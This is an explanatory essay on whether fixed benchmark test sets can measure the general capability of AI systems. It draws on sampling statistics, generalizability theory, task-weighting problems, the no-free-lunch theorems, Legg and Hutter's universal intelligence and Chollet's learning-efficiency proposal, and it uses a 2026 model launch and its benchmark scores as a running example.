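# Can Fixed Test Sets Measure General-Purpose AI? The Argument from Open-Ended Tasks

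## The argument and the terms it uses

A benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI systems, with a rule for scoring the results. Benchmarking developed around single skills, such as transcribing speech or translating text, and the tasks closely resembled the work that users wanted done. The leading systems are now general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Developers still publish benchmark scores for these systems, and readers often take a high score as a sign of general ability. Critics object that no fixed list of tasks can support that conclusion, because there is no limit to the tasks that people can give such a system.

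The launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a recent case. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at a press briefing on the launch. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman was speaking of the model as a whole, and OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. The press made the connection between the score and AGI. Business Standard called ARC-AGI-3 "the number to watch" in *OpenAI's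 GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

Astra improved far more on ARC-AGI-3 than on two other measures. In OpenAI's own table, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so Astra's score is an enormous advance on that benchmark. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number, the two models are almost level, at 60.9 for Sol and 61.2 for Astra. Astra ranked markedly lower than Sol on GDPval-AA v2, a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that makes ARC-AGI-3, did not take Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. Its president, Greg Kamradt, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", in a passage that Live Science quotes; the benchmark's environments are closed puzzles, unlike most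 of the world.

### Terms

An *item* is one scored question or task in a test, for example one level of an ARC-AGI-3 game. A *fixed test set* is a finite list of items that the test's makers choose in advance and give to every system. The *task space* contains every task that people could ask a system to do. The *target domain* is the set of tasks that someone wants to make a claim about, based on the score. For a speech-recognition test, the target domain might be transcribing recorded telephone calls in English. When the claim is about general capability, the target domain is the whole task space.

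*Capability* means what a system can do under stated conditions, either at all or at a stated success rate. The conditions can matter a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores. Astra reached 99.9% with software that preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and 62.7% with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The scores are consistent because they describe what Astra can do under different conditions.

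*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what people say it measures. The term comes from psychological testing, which measures traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give a simple example of how construct validity fails. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a school mathematics competition. Contestants can't use calculators, so the questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A system's score is therefore evidence of how well it solves problems with easy numbers, but a poor guide to how it would do on similar problems with large ones.

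### The argument in five steps

1. A general-purpose system can be given any of an unbounded set of tasks.
2. That set changes over time, partly because people use AI.
3. A test set is finite, and its makers fix it in advance.
4. A score supports a claim only about the tasks that the test represents.
5. Therefore no fixed test set measures general capability.

Premise 1 is stronger than the usual definition of general-purpose AI, because the argument needs an endless list of tasks and "a wide variety of tasks" could be a finite one. The Astra launch provides an example of premise 2. Axios reported that OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a task that exists only because AI models do. Premise 3 is true of each edition of a benchmark, but not always of everything published under the benchmark's name. ARC-AGI is in its third generation, and OpenAI's table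 gives version numbers for several tests and a version date for one. The argument depends most on premise 4, and particularly on the word "represents", since a test can represent tasks that it does not contain.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses leaked test items and training to the test. These are separate problems, because the argument would hold even if no system had seen an item beforehand and no developer had optimized for the score.

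### Three conclusions of rising strength

People draw at least three conclusions from these premises, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The mildest claim is that a given benchmark does not represent the domain its users say it does. This requires only premise 4 and a comparison between the benchmark and the domain. The AIME example is of this kind. The criticism would hold even if the number of mathematical problems were finite and never changed, and a better choice of problems would fix the flaw.

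A bolder conclusion is that no fixed set can be representative of what people may ask a general-purpose system to do. This conclusion depends on all four premises, and premise 1 has to mean more than that there are very many tasks, because we can learn a good deal about an infinite population from a properly drawn finite sample. Testers would be unable to draw such a sample if they lacked a *sampling frame*, a list or rule from which they could draw tasks with known probability. Premise 2 gives a different reason for the conclusion, since a set that represents the task space when testers draw it might no longer do so a year later.

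The strongest conclusion is that general capability cannot be measured at all. Premises 1 to 4 do not establish this, because premise 3 concerns only fixed test sets. The argument would also need a premise that no other method works, including drawing new tasks for every test and observing systems in use. Alternatively, one could argue that "general capability" names no definite quantity, because nobody can settle how much each task should count.

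Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, offer notation that helps to keep these conclusions apart. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a set of tasks, possibly infinite, and let $Q$ be a probability measure on it, which fixes how much each kind of task counts. Let $f_M(t)$ be the performance of model $M$ on task $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The general performance of the model is its average over the whole task space:

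$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

A benchmark uses a fixed subset $S$ of the tasks and some rule $F$ for combining the results:

$$E_S(M) = F\big((f_M(t))_{t \in S}\big)$$

The dispute is over whether $E_S$ is any guide to $E_G$. Dhar and colleagues reject the assumption that the same tasks remain representative, which they call "stability". They imagine an engineer who builds a robot to do well at handball and badminton, only for it to fail at polo. The example illustrates the worry but isn't evidence for it, because the failure is hypothetical.

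They think evaluators can measure general performance by specifying a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of the test. Any such sample is finite, so their objection is to a set that stays in use while $Q$ changes, and premise 2 matters far more to them than premise 1. They also assume that someone can say what $Q$ is, which a defender of the boldest conclusion would deny.

### The 2021 paper

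The main early statement of the argument is *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Raji, Bender and colleagues. The title refers to a 1974 Sesame Street picture book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms follow no system, with one for carrots and another for things you find on a wall. Grover finally opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues see the same fault in benchmarks presented as tests of general ability. The 2020 workshop version of the paper puts this most plainly, contrasting the "closed and finite scope" of such benchmarks with the "open and infinite contexts" to which people apply them.

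Raji and colleagues examine two cases. The first is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of object recognition. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Its makers took the categories almost entirely from WordNet, a database of English words that researchers in another field had built for another purpose. The photographs were also unevenly distributed across countries. Raji and colleagues cite a count for the 2011 version in which 45% of the images came from the United States and little more than 2% from China and India together.

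GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of English-language tasks, most of which require a system to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences. Its makers gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then discarded tasks with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. Of the remaining tasks, four tested inference, two concerned single sentences and two concerned similarity and paraphrase. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". That statement links a score to general ability more directly than anything in OpenAI's launch materials for Astra.

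Raji and colleagues call the tasks in such benchmarks "samples of convenience", meaning that the developers used what they could easily get. Two cases are weak evidence for a criticism of a whole practice, but a later review partly supports it. Bean and colleagues examined 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. The developers took items only from readily accessible data sets in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and partly from such sets in another 27.0%. The criticism therefore fits a large minority of benchmarks, though in 55.2% the developers had at least partly defined a task space and chosen items from it deliberately. The rarity of random sampling is perhaps more telling than the use of convenient data, since only 17.1% of the benchmarks involved any random sampling from a defined task space.

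In their central claim, Raji and colleagues go further, arguing that the aim of measuring general-purpose capabilities "cannot be adequately embodied in data-defined benchmarks". They add that enlarging a benchmark would not solve the problem. The facts about ImageNet and GLUE cannot establish that no fixed test set can be representative. They show that two influential benchmarks are unrepresentative, which leaves open whether someone could build a representative one. The general claim has to rest on the contrast between finite tests and open contexts, and on the paper's further point that every data set reflects the perspective of the people who compiled it. Change over time plays only a small part in the argument, mainly in the remark that ImageNet belongs to a particular period.

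Raji and colleagues set AGI aside and wrote about general versions of particular skills, such as seeing or understanding language. They granted that benchmarks are useful for concrete, well-scoped tasks and wanted researchers to go back to using them that way. For broader abilities they recommended other methods, including audits, adversarial tests (which look for inputs that make a system fail) and close analysis of errors. They would have had little reason to recommend these methods if they thought general capability could not be measured at all, though they did not promise that the methods together would measure it.

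General benchmarks in 2026 set more practical tasks than GLUE, which asked for judgements about sentences. OSWorld 2.0 has a system operate a computer, and Astra took about 40 minutes per task on it. Agents' Last Exam consists of realistic office tasks, and AutomationBench consists of business workflows with several steps. Some developers also plan what their benchmarks cover. *OmniaBench* (2026) organises its tasks along ten dimensions of capability, from planning and tool use to reliability and safety. This at least partly answers the complaint that the choice of tasks is arbitrary, although somebody still has to show that the ten dimensions cover the ground. ARC Prize maintains that static benchmarks "do not have the bandwidth required to measure the full spectrum of intelligence" and offers its interactive games as the remedy, though each edition of those games is still a finite collection.

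### The main replies

Opponents challenge different parts of the argument. Statisticians can reply that a random sample supports conclusions about a task space of any size, provided one can draw such a sample. The psychologist Charles Spearman held that any varied set of mental tests measures the same general factor, and if something similar is true of AI systems, premise 4 fails. Others would take test items from records of what people actually ask AI systems to do, which would supply the missing sampling frame. Premise 3 no longer holds if a program generates new items for each test or chooses each item based on earlier answers. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for closely studying systems as they work on long, open-ended projects, to gather evidence that standard benchmarks miss. Defenders of finite tests can also point out that doctors and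 lawyers do open-ended work but are licensed through finite exams. A more modest proposal is to give up on measuring general capability and test a system only for one domain and one decision, such as whether a hospital should use it to summarise patients' records.

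## What a finite sample shows about a defined set of tasks

Pollsters question about a thousand people and draw conclusions about millions. A test of an AI system can work the same way if the test's makers know which tasks they are sampling from. Suppose a retailer wants to know how often a system correctly translates the ten thousand product descriptions in its catalogue. Grading every translation would cost too much, so the retailer has a translator grade a random sample and uses the success rate in that sample as an estimate for the whole catalogue.

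### How many items are enough

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality in 1963 that answers this. Let $\mu$ be the system's average score over the whole domain, with every task scored between 0 and 1, and let $\bar{X}_n$ be its average over $n$ randomly drawn items. The inequality limits the probability that the two differ by a margin $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr\left[\,|\bar{X}_n - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\,\right] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

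If testers will accept a probability of at most $\delta$ that their estimate is that far out, they can solve for the number of items:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of 3 percentage points and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.03 and $\delta$ is 0.05. The numerator is $\ln 40$, or about 3.689, and the denominator is 0.0018, which gives a little over 2,049, so 2,050 random items are enough. Because the margin is squared in the denominator, reducing it to 1 point raises the number of items needed to about 18,400.

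The formula does not depend on the size of the domain. It holds for independent draws from an infinite domain and for draws without replacement from a finite list. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) credits the result behind this extension to Hoeffding, and *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) gives the inequality in the form used here. A finite domain slightly reduces the required sample. Under the tighter bound in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013), the reduction is larger when the sample covers more of the domain, so about 1,700 descriptions would be enough for a catalogue of ten thousand. For a catalogue of ten million, the reduction is negligible.

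Test theorists have long accepted infinite domains. In *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, McDonald (2003) even argues that an infinite domain of items defines a psychological attribute uniquely. His argument and Hoeffding's formula both depend on the assumption that a domain exists.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula works only if testers have a sampling frame, draw from it at random, keep the draws independent and limit their claims to a domain that hasn't changed. Without a frame, "at random" has no meaning. A catalogue is a frame because every description in it has a definite chance of selection. Nobody can say what chance a particular love letter or patent should have of being selected from "translation", so that category is not a frame.

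The chances need not be equal, as long as testers know them. If long descriptions are twice as likely as short ones to enter the sample, the retailer can give each long one half the weight. Selection can bias the estimate when the chances are unknown. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrate this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* using PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated their satisfaction with a language model's responses. They drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then estimated average satisfaction as though the draws had been random. The bias was moderate and did not shrink as the samples grew. Their 95% intervals contained the true average well under 95% of the time, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value.

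Kawano and colleagues introduced this bias themselves, so the result doesn't tell us how biased any actual benchmark is. But the selection was slight. When they sampled 5% of the responses, the correlation between a response's rating and its being in the sample had a magnitude of only 0.029. SuperGLUE rejected proposed tasks with complicated formats or too little room for improvement. That selection may well have been stronger, and no one can check from the tasks that were kept.

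Independence applies between the items and the system as well as among the items. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list it first among the conditions for using a score to infer performance on unseen cases. Developers violate this condition if, for example, they train the system on the test items. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that weaker conditions can suffice, though these often require a larger sample.

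A score also describes the domain as it was when testers drew the items. If the retailer starts selling furniture, last year's score is still a sound estimate for last year's catalogue, but it doesn't measure performance on furniture. The retailer can draw a new sample from the new catalogue, so change over time is an argument against using the same items for years, but not against sampling.

### Items that come in families

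Benchmark makers often write items in groups that share a text, a template or a kind of task. Suppose testers who want to make a claim about office work pick 20 kinds of task at random from several hundred and write about a hundred items of each kind, 2,050 in all. A system that does well on one expense report will probably do well on the next, so the second report adds little information.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much such a sample loses. His *design effect*, as *GYROval* (2026) gives it, is

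$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of items in a family and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if items in the same family are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all give the same result. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information. Here $\bar{n}$ is 102.5. With $\rho$ at 0.3 the design effect is 31.45, and 2,050 items are worth about 65. As a rough guide, 65 independent items in Hoeffding's formula give a margin of about 17 points instead of 3.

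Writing more items of the same 20 kinds is almost useless. Doubling the test to 4,100 items raises the equivalent number of independent items from about 65 to about 66, and adding more could never raise it above 67. If the testers instead spread their original 2,050 items over 205 kinds of task, with ten items of each kind, the test would be equivalent to about 554 independent items.

An intraclass correlation of 0.3 is realistic for at least one benchmark. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports the effect of clustering on three benchmarks, using results from models made by the AI developer Anthropic. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for clustering made its standard error (the usual measure of sampling uncertainty) 1.88 times what it would be if all 2,500 questions were treated as independent, which corresponds to an intraclass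 correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the ratio was 3.05, so the questions gave about as much precision as a thousand independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. The loss of precision varies a great deal between benchmarks, so testers have to measure it for each one.

The standard corrections for clustering tend to understate the error when a test has few task families. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters, so a test with twenty kinds of office task would have far too few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against relying on these corrections in small tests.

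How much clustering reduces precision depends on whether the task families are the whole domain or only a sample of it. If an office had only 20 kinds of task and the testers sampled from every one, similarity between items of the same kind would not make the estimate less precise. *GYROval* credits Abadie and colleagues with the general point that whether clustering matters depends on how the sample was drawn, not on correlation alone. The same scores on the same items can therefore give a precise estimate for those 20 kinds of task but an imprecise one for work in general.

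Families can also be hard to see. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that a benchmark usually phrases each question only one way, and that the same people or process write all the questions. Language models are sensitive to wording, so a quirk of style can bias results in one direction across the whole test. Adding more questions from the same source would not correct this. Jo and Wilson suggest testing several rewordings of each question, though they concede that no program can generate rewordings that match how people would naturally phrase it.

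### Scores as samples of possible observations

Items are only one source of variation in scores. A system may answer the same question differently on another occasion, and another rater may mark the same answer differently. Psychologists use *generalizability theory* to deal with all of these sources together. Its founding book is Cronbach, Gleser and Nanda (1972), *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and Robert Brennan wrote a standard textbook on it in 2001.

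In this theory a score is a sample of all the observations that testers might have made. They begin by declaring a *universe*, meaning the kinds of item, occasion and rater over which they want to generalize. The *universe score* is the average that the test-taker would get over every observation in that universe, and the error of a test is the gap between the score and this average. For a single system, and leaving out interactions between the sources, the variance of the error is

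$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_T}{n_T} + \frac{\sigma^2_I}{n_T n_I} + \frac{\sigma^2_O}{n_O} + \frac{\sigma^2_R}{n_R}$$

Here $\sigma^2_T$ is the variance between task types, $\sigma^2_I$ between items of the same type, $\sigma^2_O$ between occasions and $\sigma^2_R$ between raters. The test has $n_T$ task types with $n_I$ items in each, and uses $n_O$ occasions and $n_R$ raters. The terms for types and items together reproduce Kish's design effect, where $\rho$ is the share of their combined variance that lies between types. Adding items without adding types reduces only the $\sigma^2_I$ term.

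A *generalizability study* first estimates the variances from trial data, and a *decision study* then uses them to predict how reliable other designs would be. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, uses a decision study to find out whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, shows why the split is worth knowing. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one made up of word problems about small tables of data and the other asking whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent when given the same question again, but their success varied more from question to question.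 The pattern was reversed for the arguments. The averages alone don't show this difference, but it affects how a tester should spend money on more runs, leaning towards new questions for the table problems and repeated attempts for the arguments.

Repeating a test does not average out the effect of a choice that stays fixed throughout it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies this to AI evaluation. Testers can reduce variation due to items, prompt wordings and repeated runs by collecting more of each, but they can reduce the effect of using one particular scoring method only by trying several methods.

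The same goes for task types. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compares human and AI raters of student writing. Its design treats the individual tasks and the raters as samples from larger universes, but every version of the exam has the same two types of task. The results can therefore extend to new tasks of those two types, but not to other types. With only two tasks of each type, the study also has little basis for estimating how much tasks differ.

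It is much easier to define a universe of tasks or methods than to sample from it. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses three families of prompts to represent "a broader universe of commonly used strategies". Three might be enough if they had been drawn at random from a list of such strategies. When researchers choose them instead, the formulas still produce a reliability figure, but applying it to the broader universe depends on the researchers' judgement that their choices are typical.

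Benchmark makers might try to avoid these problems by making claims only about the items they tested. NIST calls accuracy on those items *benchmark accuracy* and distinguishes it from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The distinction affects rankings. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such cases, there is not enough evidence to conclude that the model with the higher score would also do better on similar questions.

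Few people have any use for benchmark accuracy alone, because they will never need those exact questions answered again. In a passage that Freiesleben and Zezulka quote, the measurement theorist Michael Kane wrote in 2013 that "generalizability is a necessary condition for the validity of almost all test score interpretations". He reasoned that almost every interpretation goes beyond what the testers observed. A school that treats a spelling score as a sign of how well a child spells is generalizing to words that were not on the test. Anyone who objects to AI benchmarks merely because they require this kind of generalization would have to object to the spelling test too.

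### How benchmark makers choose their items

Whether a benchmark score supports a conclusion about the full set of tasks depends on how the benchmark's developers chose the items. The review by Bean and colleagues is the best evidence on current practice. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences and searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those articles, excluded 77 and answered a standard set of questions about each of the remaining 445.

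Random sampling was used in 17.1% of the benchmarks, but only 7.0%, or about 31 benchmarks, relied on it alone. More often, benchmark makers defined a task space and deliberately picked items from it, or filtered a larger collection by fixed rules. Such selection may well produce a good spread of items, but the probability of selecting each item is unknown, so Hoeffding's formula does not apply. In any case, only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

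These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is moderate at best. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops at 2024. Still, random sampling would have to be several times more common than the reviewers found to count as normal practice.

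Even the 7.0% figure makes the field look somewhat better than it is, because a random sample supports claims only about the collection it came from. Bean and colleagues give as an example of random sampling a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn informal text into academic prose, using passages from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. Its results generalize to similar passages there, but not necessarily to a student's rough notes.

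When there is no sampling frame, analysts usually assume one. Miller's formulas depend on the assumption that the questions were drawn from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Jo and Wilson describe benchmark questions as draws from a distribution that the makers define only implicitly, through what they choose to include. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, designed 228 tasks, mostly related to software engineering, for a recent version of its test. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes such tasks as "thought to be sampled from some relevant task distribution". The assumption is reasonable for calculating the least uncertainty a score could have. It cannot show that the score represents performance on any particular set of tasks, because the population is defined only as whatever the test items are typical of.

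Raji and colleagues were therefore right that enlarging a general benchmark would not make it representative. The problem is the lack of a sampling frame, not the benchmark's finite size. Two thousand well-spread items from a good frame would be enough, but without a frame, even two million would leave as much doubt as two thousand. A retailer's catalogue is a frame, and a record of what users have asked may provide one for a particular service. Nobody has one for everything that people could ask a general-purpose system to do.

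## Tasks without a boundary or agreed weights

Suppose testers had a complete list of everything people could ask a general-purpose system to do, and testing cost nothing. They could run every system on every task, so there would be no sampling error. But to combine the results into a judgement of general capability, they would still have to decide how much each task counts.

### How weights decide a ranking

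Two hypothetical systems are tested on coding and law. System A scores 90 on coding and 50 on law, while system B scores 70 and 75. If coding has 70% of the weight, A's average is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50, or 78, and B's is 71.5. If coding has 30%, A's average falls to 62 and B's rises to 73.5. A leads only when coding has more than five-ninths of the weight, about 56%. Only the weights change between the two comparisons and the scores are exact, so a larger sample would not settle which system is better.

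Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A third system with 95 on coding and 80 on law would beat both A and B under any weighting. Testers can also say, without choosing weights, that B's average lies between 70 and 75 and A's between 50 and 90. But neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol wins under every weighting, since Astra is far ahead on ARC-AGI-3 and behind on GDPval-AA v2. The more kinds of task a comparison covers, the more chances there are for the system that trails on most of them to lead on one.

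An average also determines how much improvement on one task offsets a decline on another. If coding has 70% of the weight and law has 30%, a gain of 3 points in coding makes up for a loss of 7 points in law. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, questions whether gains and losses can be offset this way. A rise of 0.05 need not be the same amount of improvement on two tasks just because both are scored from 0 to 1. Even if it were, better coding would not help a law firm whose assistant cites cases that don't exist.

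### Why equal weights are not neutral

Counting every category equally avoids choosing weights, but the result then depends on how the tasks are divided into categories. *OmniaBench* has 354 narrow domains grouped into 90 broad ones, under three headings (consumer apps, business services and employees' work). Business services account for 186 of the narrow domains, 38 of the broad ones and one of the three headings, so equal weighting could give them 53%, 42% or 33% of the total, depending on the level at which it is applied. *OmniaBench* takes its consumer categories from app stores and its business ones partly from industry classifications, so the number of domains in each area depends partly on how finely those sources divide it.

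Tasks with equal weights can also have unequal influence on an average score, a point Reynolds takes from the psychometrician Robert Brennan. If every system scores between 68 and 72 on law but coding scores range from 40 to 90, an equally weighted average will rank the systems almost entirely by coding.

One might try to avoid these problems by ignoring domains and weighting every possible task equally. The *no-free-lunch theorems* describe the consequences of equal weighting. David Wolpert proved a version for learning systems in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search and optimization in 1997. In the simplest learning version, each task assigns a correct label to every input in a finite set. A learner sees some of the labels and predicts the rest.

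A learner sees the labels of eight out of ten emails, each either spam or not, and has to predict the other two. Those two labels have four possible combinations. Predicting "spam" for both gets two right in one combination, one right in two combinations and none right in the last, for an average of one. Any other pair of predictions has the same average. So averaged over all four combinations, a learner that studied the eight labelled emails carefully does no better than one that ignored them.

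The same holds for any number of inputs. If there are $k$ possible labels, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all possible assignments and $\text{acc}(L, f)$ is the expected accuracy of learner $L$ on the unseen inputs under assignment $f$, then for every learner

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \text{acc}(L, f) = \frac{1}{k}$$

This result requires testers to score only unseen inputs, since a learner could otherwise gain by memorising, and to treat all mistakes as equally bad. Most importantly, it gives every assignment of labels the same weight. Nearly all assignments are patternless, so under equal weighting the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the ones it hasn't.

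The theorem rules out calling one learner better than another over all possible tasks without giving some tasks more weight than others. It doesn't show that actual systems are equally good at the work people give them, because real spam has patterns and people rarely want a system to predict random labels.

### Weighting tasks by their simplicity

An infinite list of tasks can't be weighted equally, because no single weight gives a finite, nonzero total. Any positive weight adds up to infinity, and a weight of zero adds up to zero. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) therefore looked for unequal weights that would not depend on anyone's choice of important tasks. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. One of their examples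 is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins both coins if it is right.

They included every environment that a computer program can describe, provided the total reward can't exceed 1. The *universal intelligence* of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ is the set of environments and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The chess computer Deep Blue would have a very low score, since chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial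 patterns elsewhere.

Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They wanted a test that would, on average, reward agents for reasoning this way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The justification does have a gap, because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, whereas a task mix reflects what people need done. For example, hospital staff need summaries of patient records even though the records are complicated.

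Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. Such a method would have to determine which shorter programs eventually finish running, and that is impossible in general. Legg and Hutter called this the main drawback of their definition but noted that one can still approximate $K$. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests replacing $K$ with a related measure by Leonid Levin that also accounts for a program's running time.

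Approximation doesn't remove the measure's dependence on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter argued that this choice hardly matters, because changing computers adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, and that number is small for reasonable computers. But the weights are powers of two, so a 20-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of about a million, and even two bits can reverse a ranking. Suppose coding and law were the only environments, and describing them took 10 and 12 bits respectively on one computer. Coding would get 80% of the weight, and A would lead B 82 to 71. If coding took 12 bits and law 10 on another computer, B would lead 74 to 58. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) lists this dependence as a problem with the measure, citing a 2015 paper by Jan Leike and Hutter.

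That paper also criticises the measure for favouring agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) makes the same criticism. Someone assessing how well a system drafts contracts or maintains software would want to give complicated environments more weight. Legg and Hutter removed the need to set weights task by task, but the weights in their formula depend on a preference for simplicity and a choice of computer, neither of which is based on what people use AI for.

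### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows, how much practice it gets and how far the task departs from that practice. If two systems started with the same knowledge and both learned to win a new game 80% of the time, one that needed ten rounds of practice would count as more intelligent than one that needed ten thousand. ARC-AGI-3 continues this approach.

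Chollet's proposal to measure how efficiently a system learns has an advantage when the tasks keep changing. A list of skills goes out of date, but a system that learns efficiently may cope with work that nobody had thought of when the test was made. However, his formula averages efficiency over a stated *scope* of tasks, weighted by how much each one matters. If system A learns new programming languages faster and system B learns new areas of law faster, people can still disagree about which matters more, just as they can when comparing skills. It is also unclear whether a system that learns games quickly would learn bookkeeping quickly.

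### Whether possible tasks form a population

Psychologists argued about the boundaries of such a set long before general-purpose AI. In *Person and Population as Psychometric Concepts* (1965), Jane Loevinger objected to treating test items as a sample from a population. She argued that a population can be infinite, but there must be some way in principle to list its members. She thought nobody could conceive of an index of all possible tests.

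McDonald thinks test theory needs infinite domains of items, but acknowledges that producing items is not like drawing people at random from a defined population. He suggests that writers probably produce their best items first, and that later ones belong less clearly to the domain and start to form subgroups. Sometimes the items run out, as they would in a test on the keys of Beethoven's nine symphonies. There may also be no rule for what belongs in the domain.

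McDonald still defends domains because he dislikes the alternative, which he calls "a vicious particularism", where the test would measure something different every time someone added or removed an item. He proposes that researchers justify the assumption of a domain each time they make it. They might be able to do that for translating product descriptions, but "everything people could ask for" excludes nothing, so an item writer can't use it to decide what to write next.

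Loevinger's objection has a partial answer for systems that take written requests. A program could list every possible message of up to a thousand characters, and testers could draw from the list at random. But almost every message would be gibberish. To get a useful sample, testers would still have to choose weights, even with a complete list, so that sensible requests were more likely to be drawn than nonsense and common requests more likely than rare ones.

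### Green, grue and general ability

Testers who can't sample from all tasks often rely on breadth instead. If a system does well in law, mathematics, coding and medicine, they may infer that it would do well in most other fields. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a problem with this kind of inference in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

An object is *grue* if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses make different predictions about any emerald first examined after that date. Finding more green emeralds before then would not favor either hypothesis, because both predict them.

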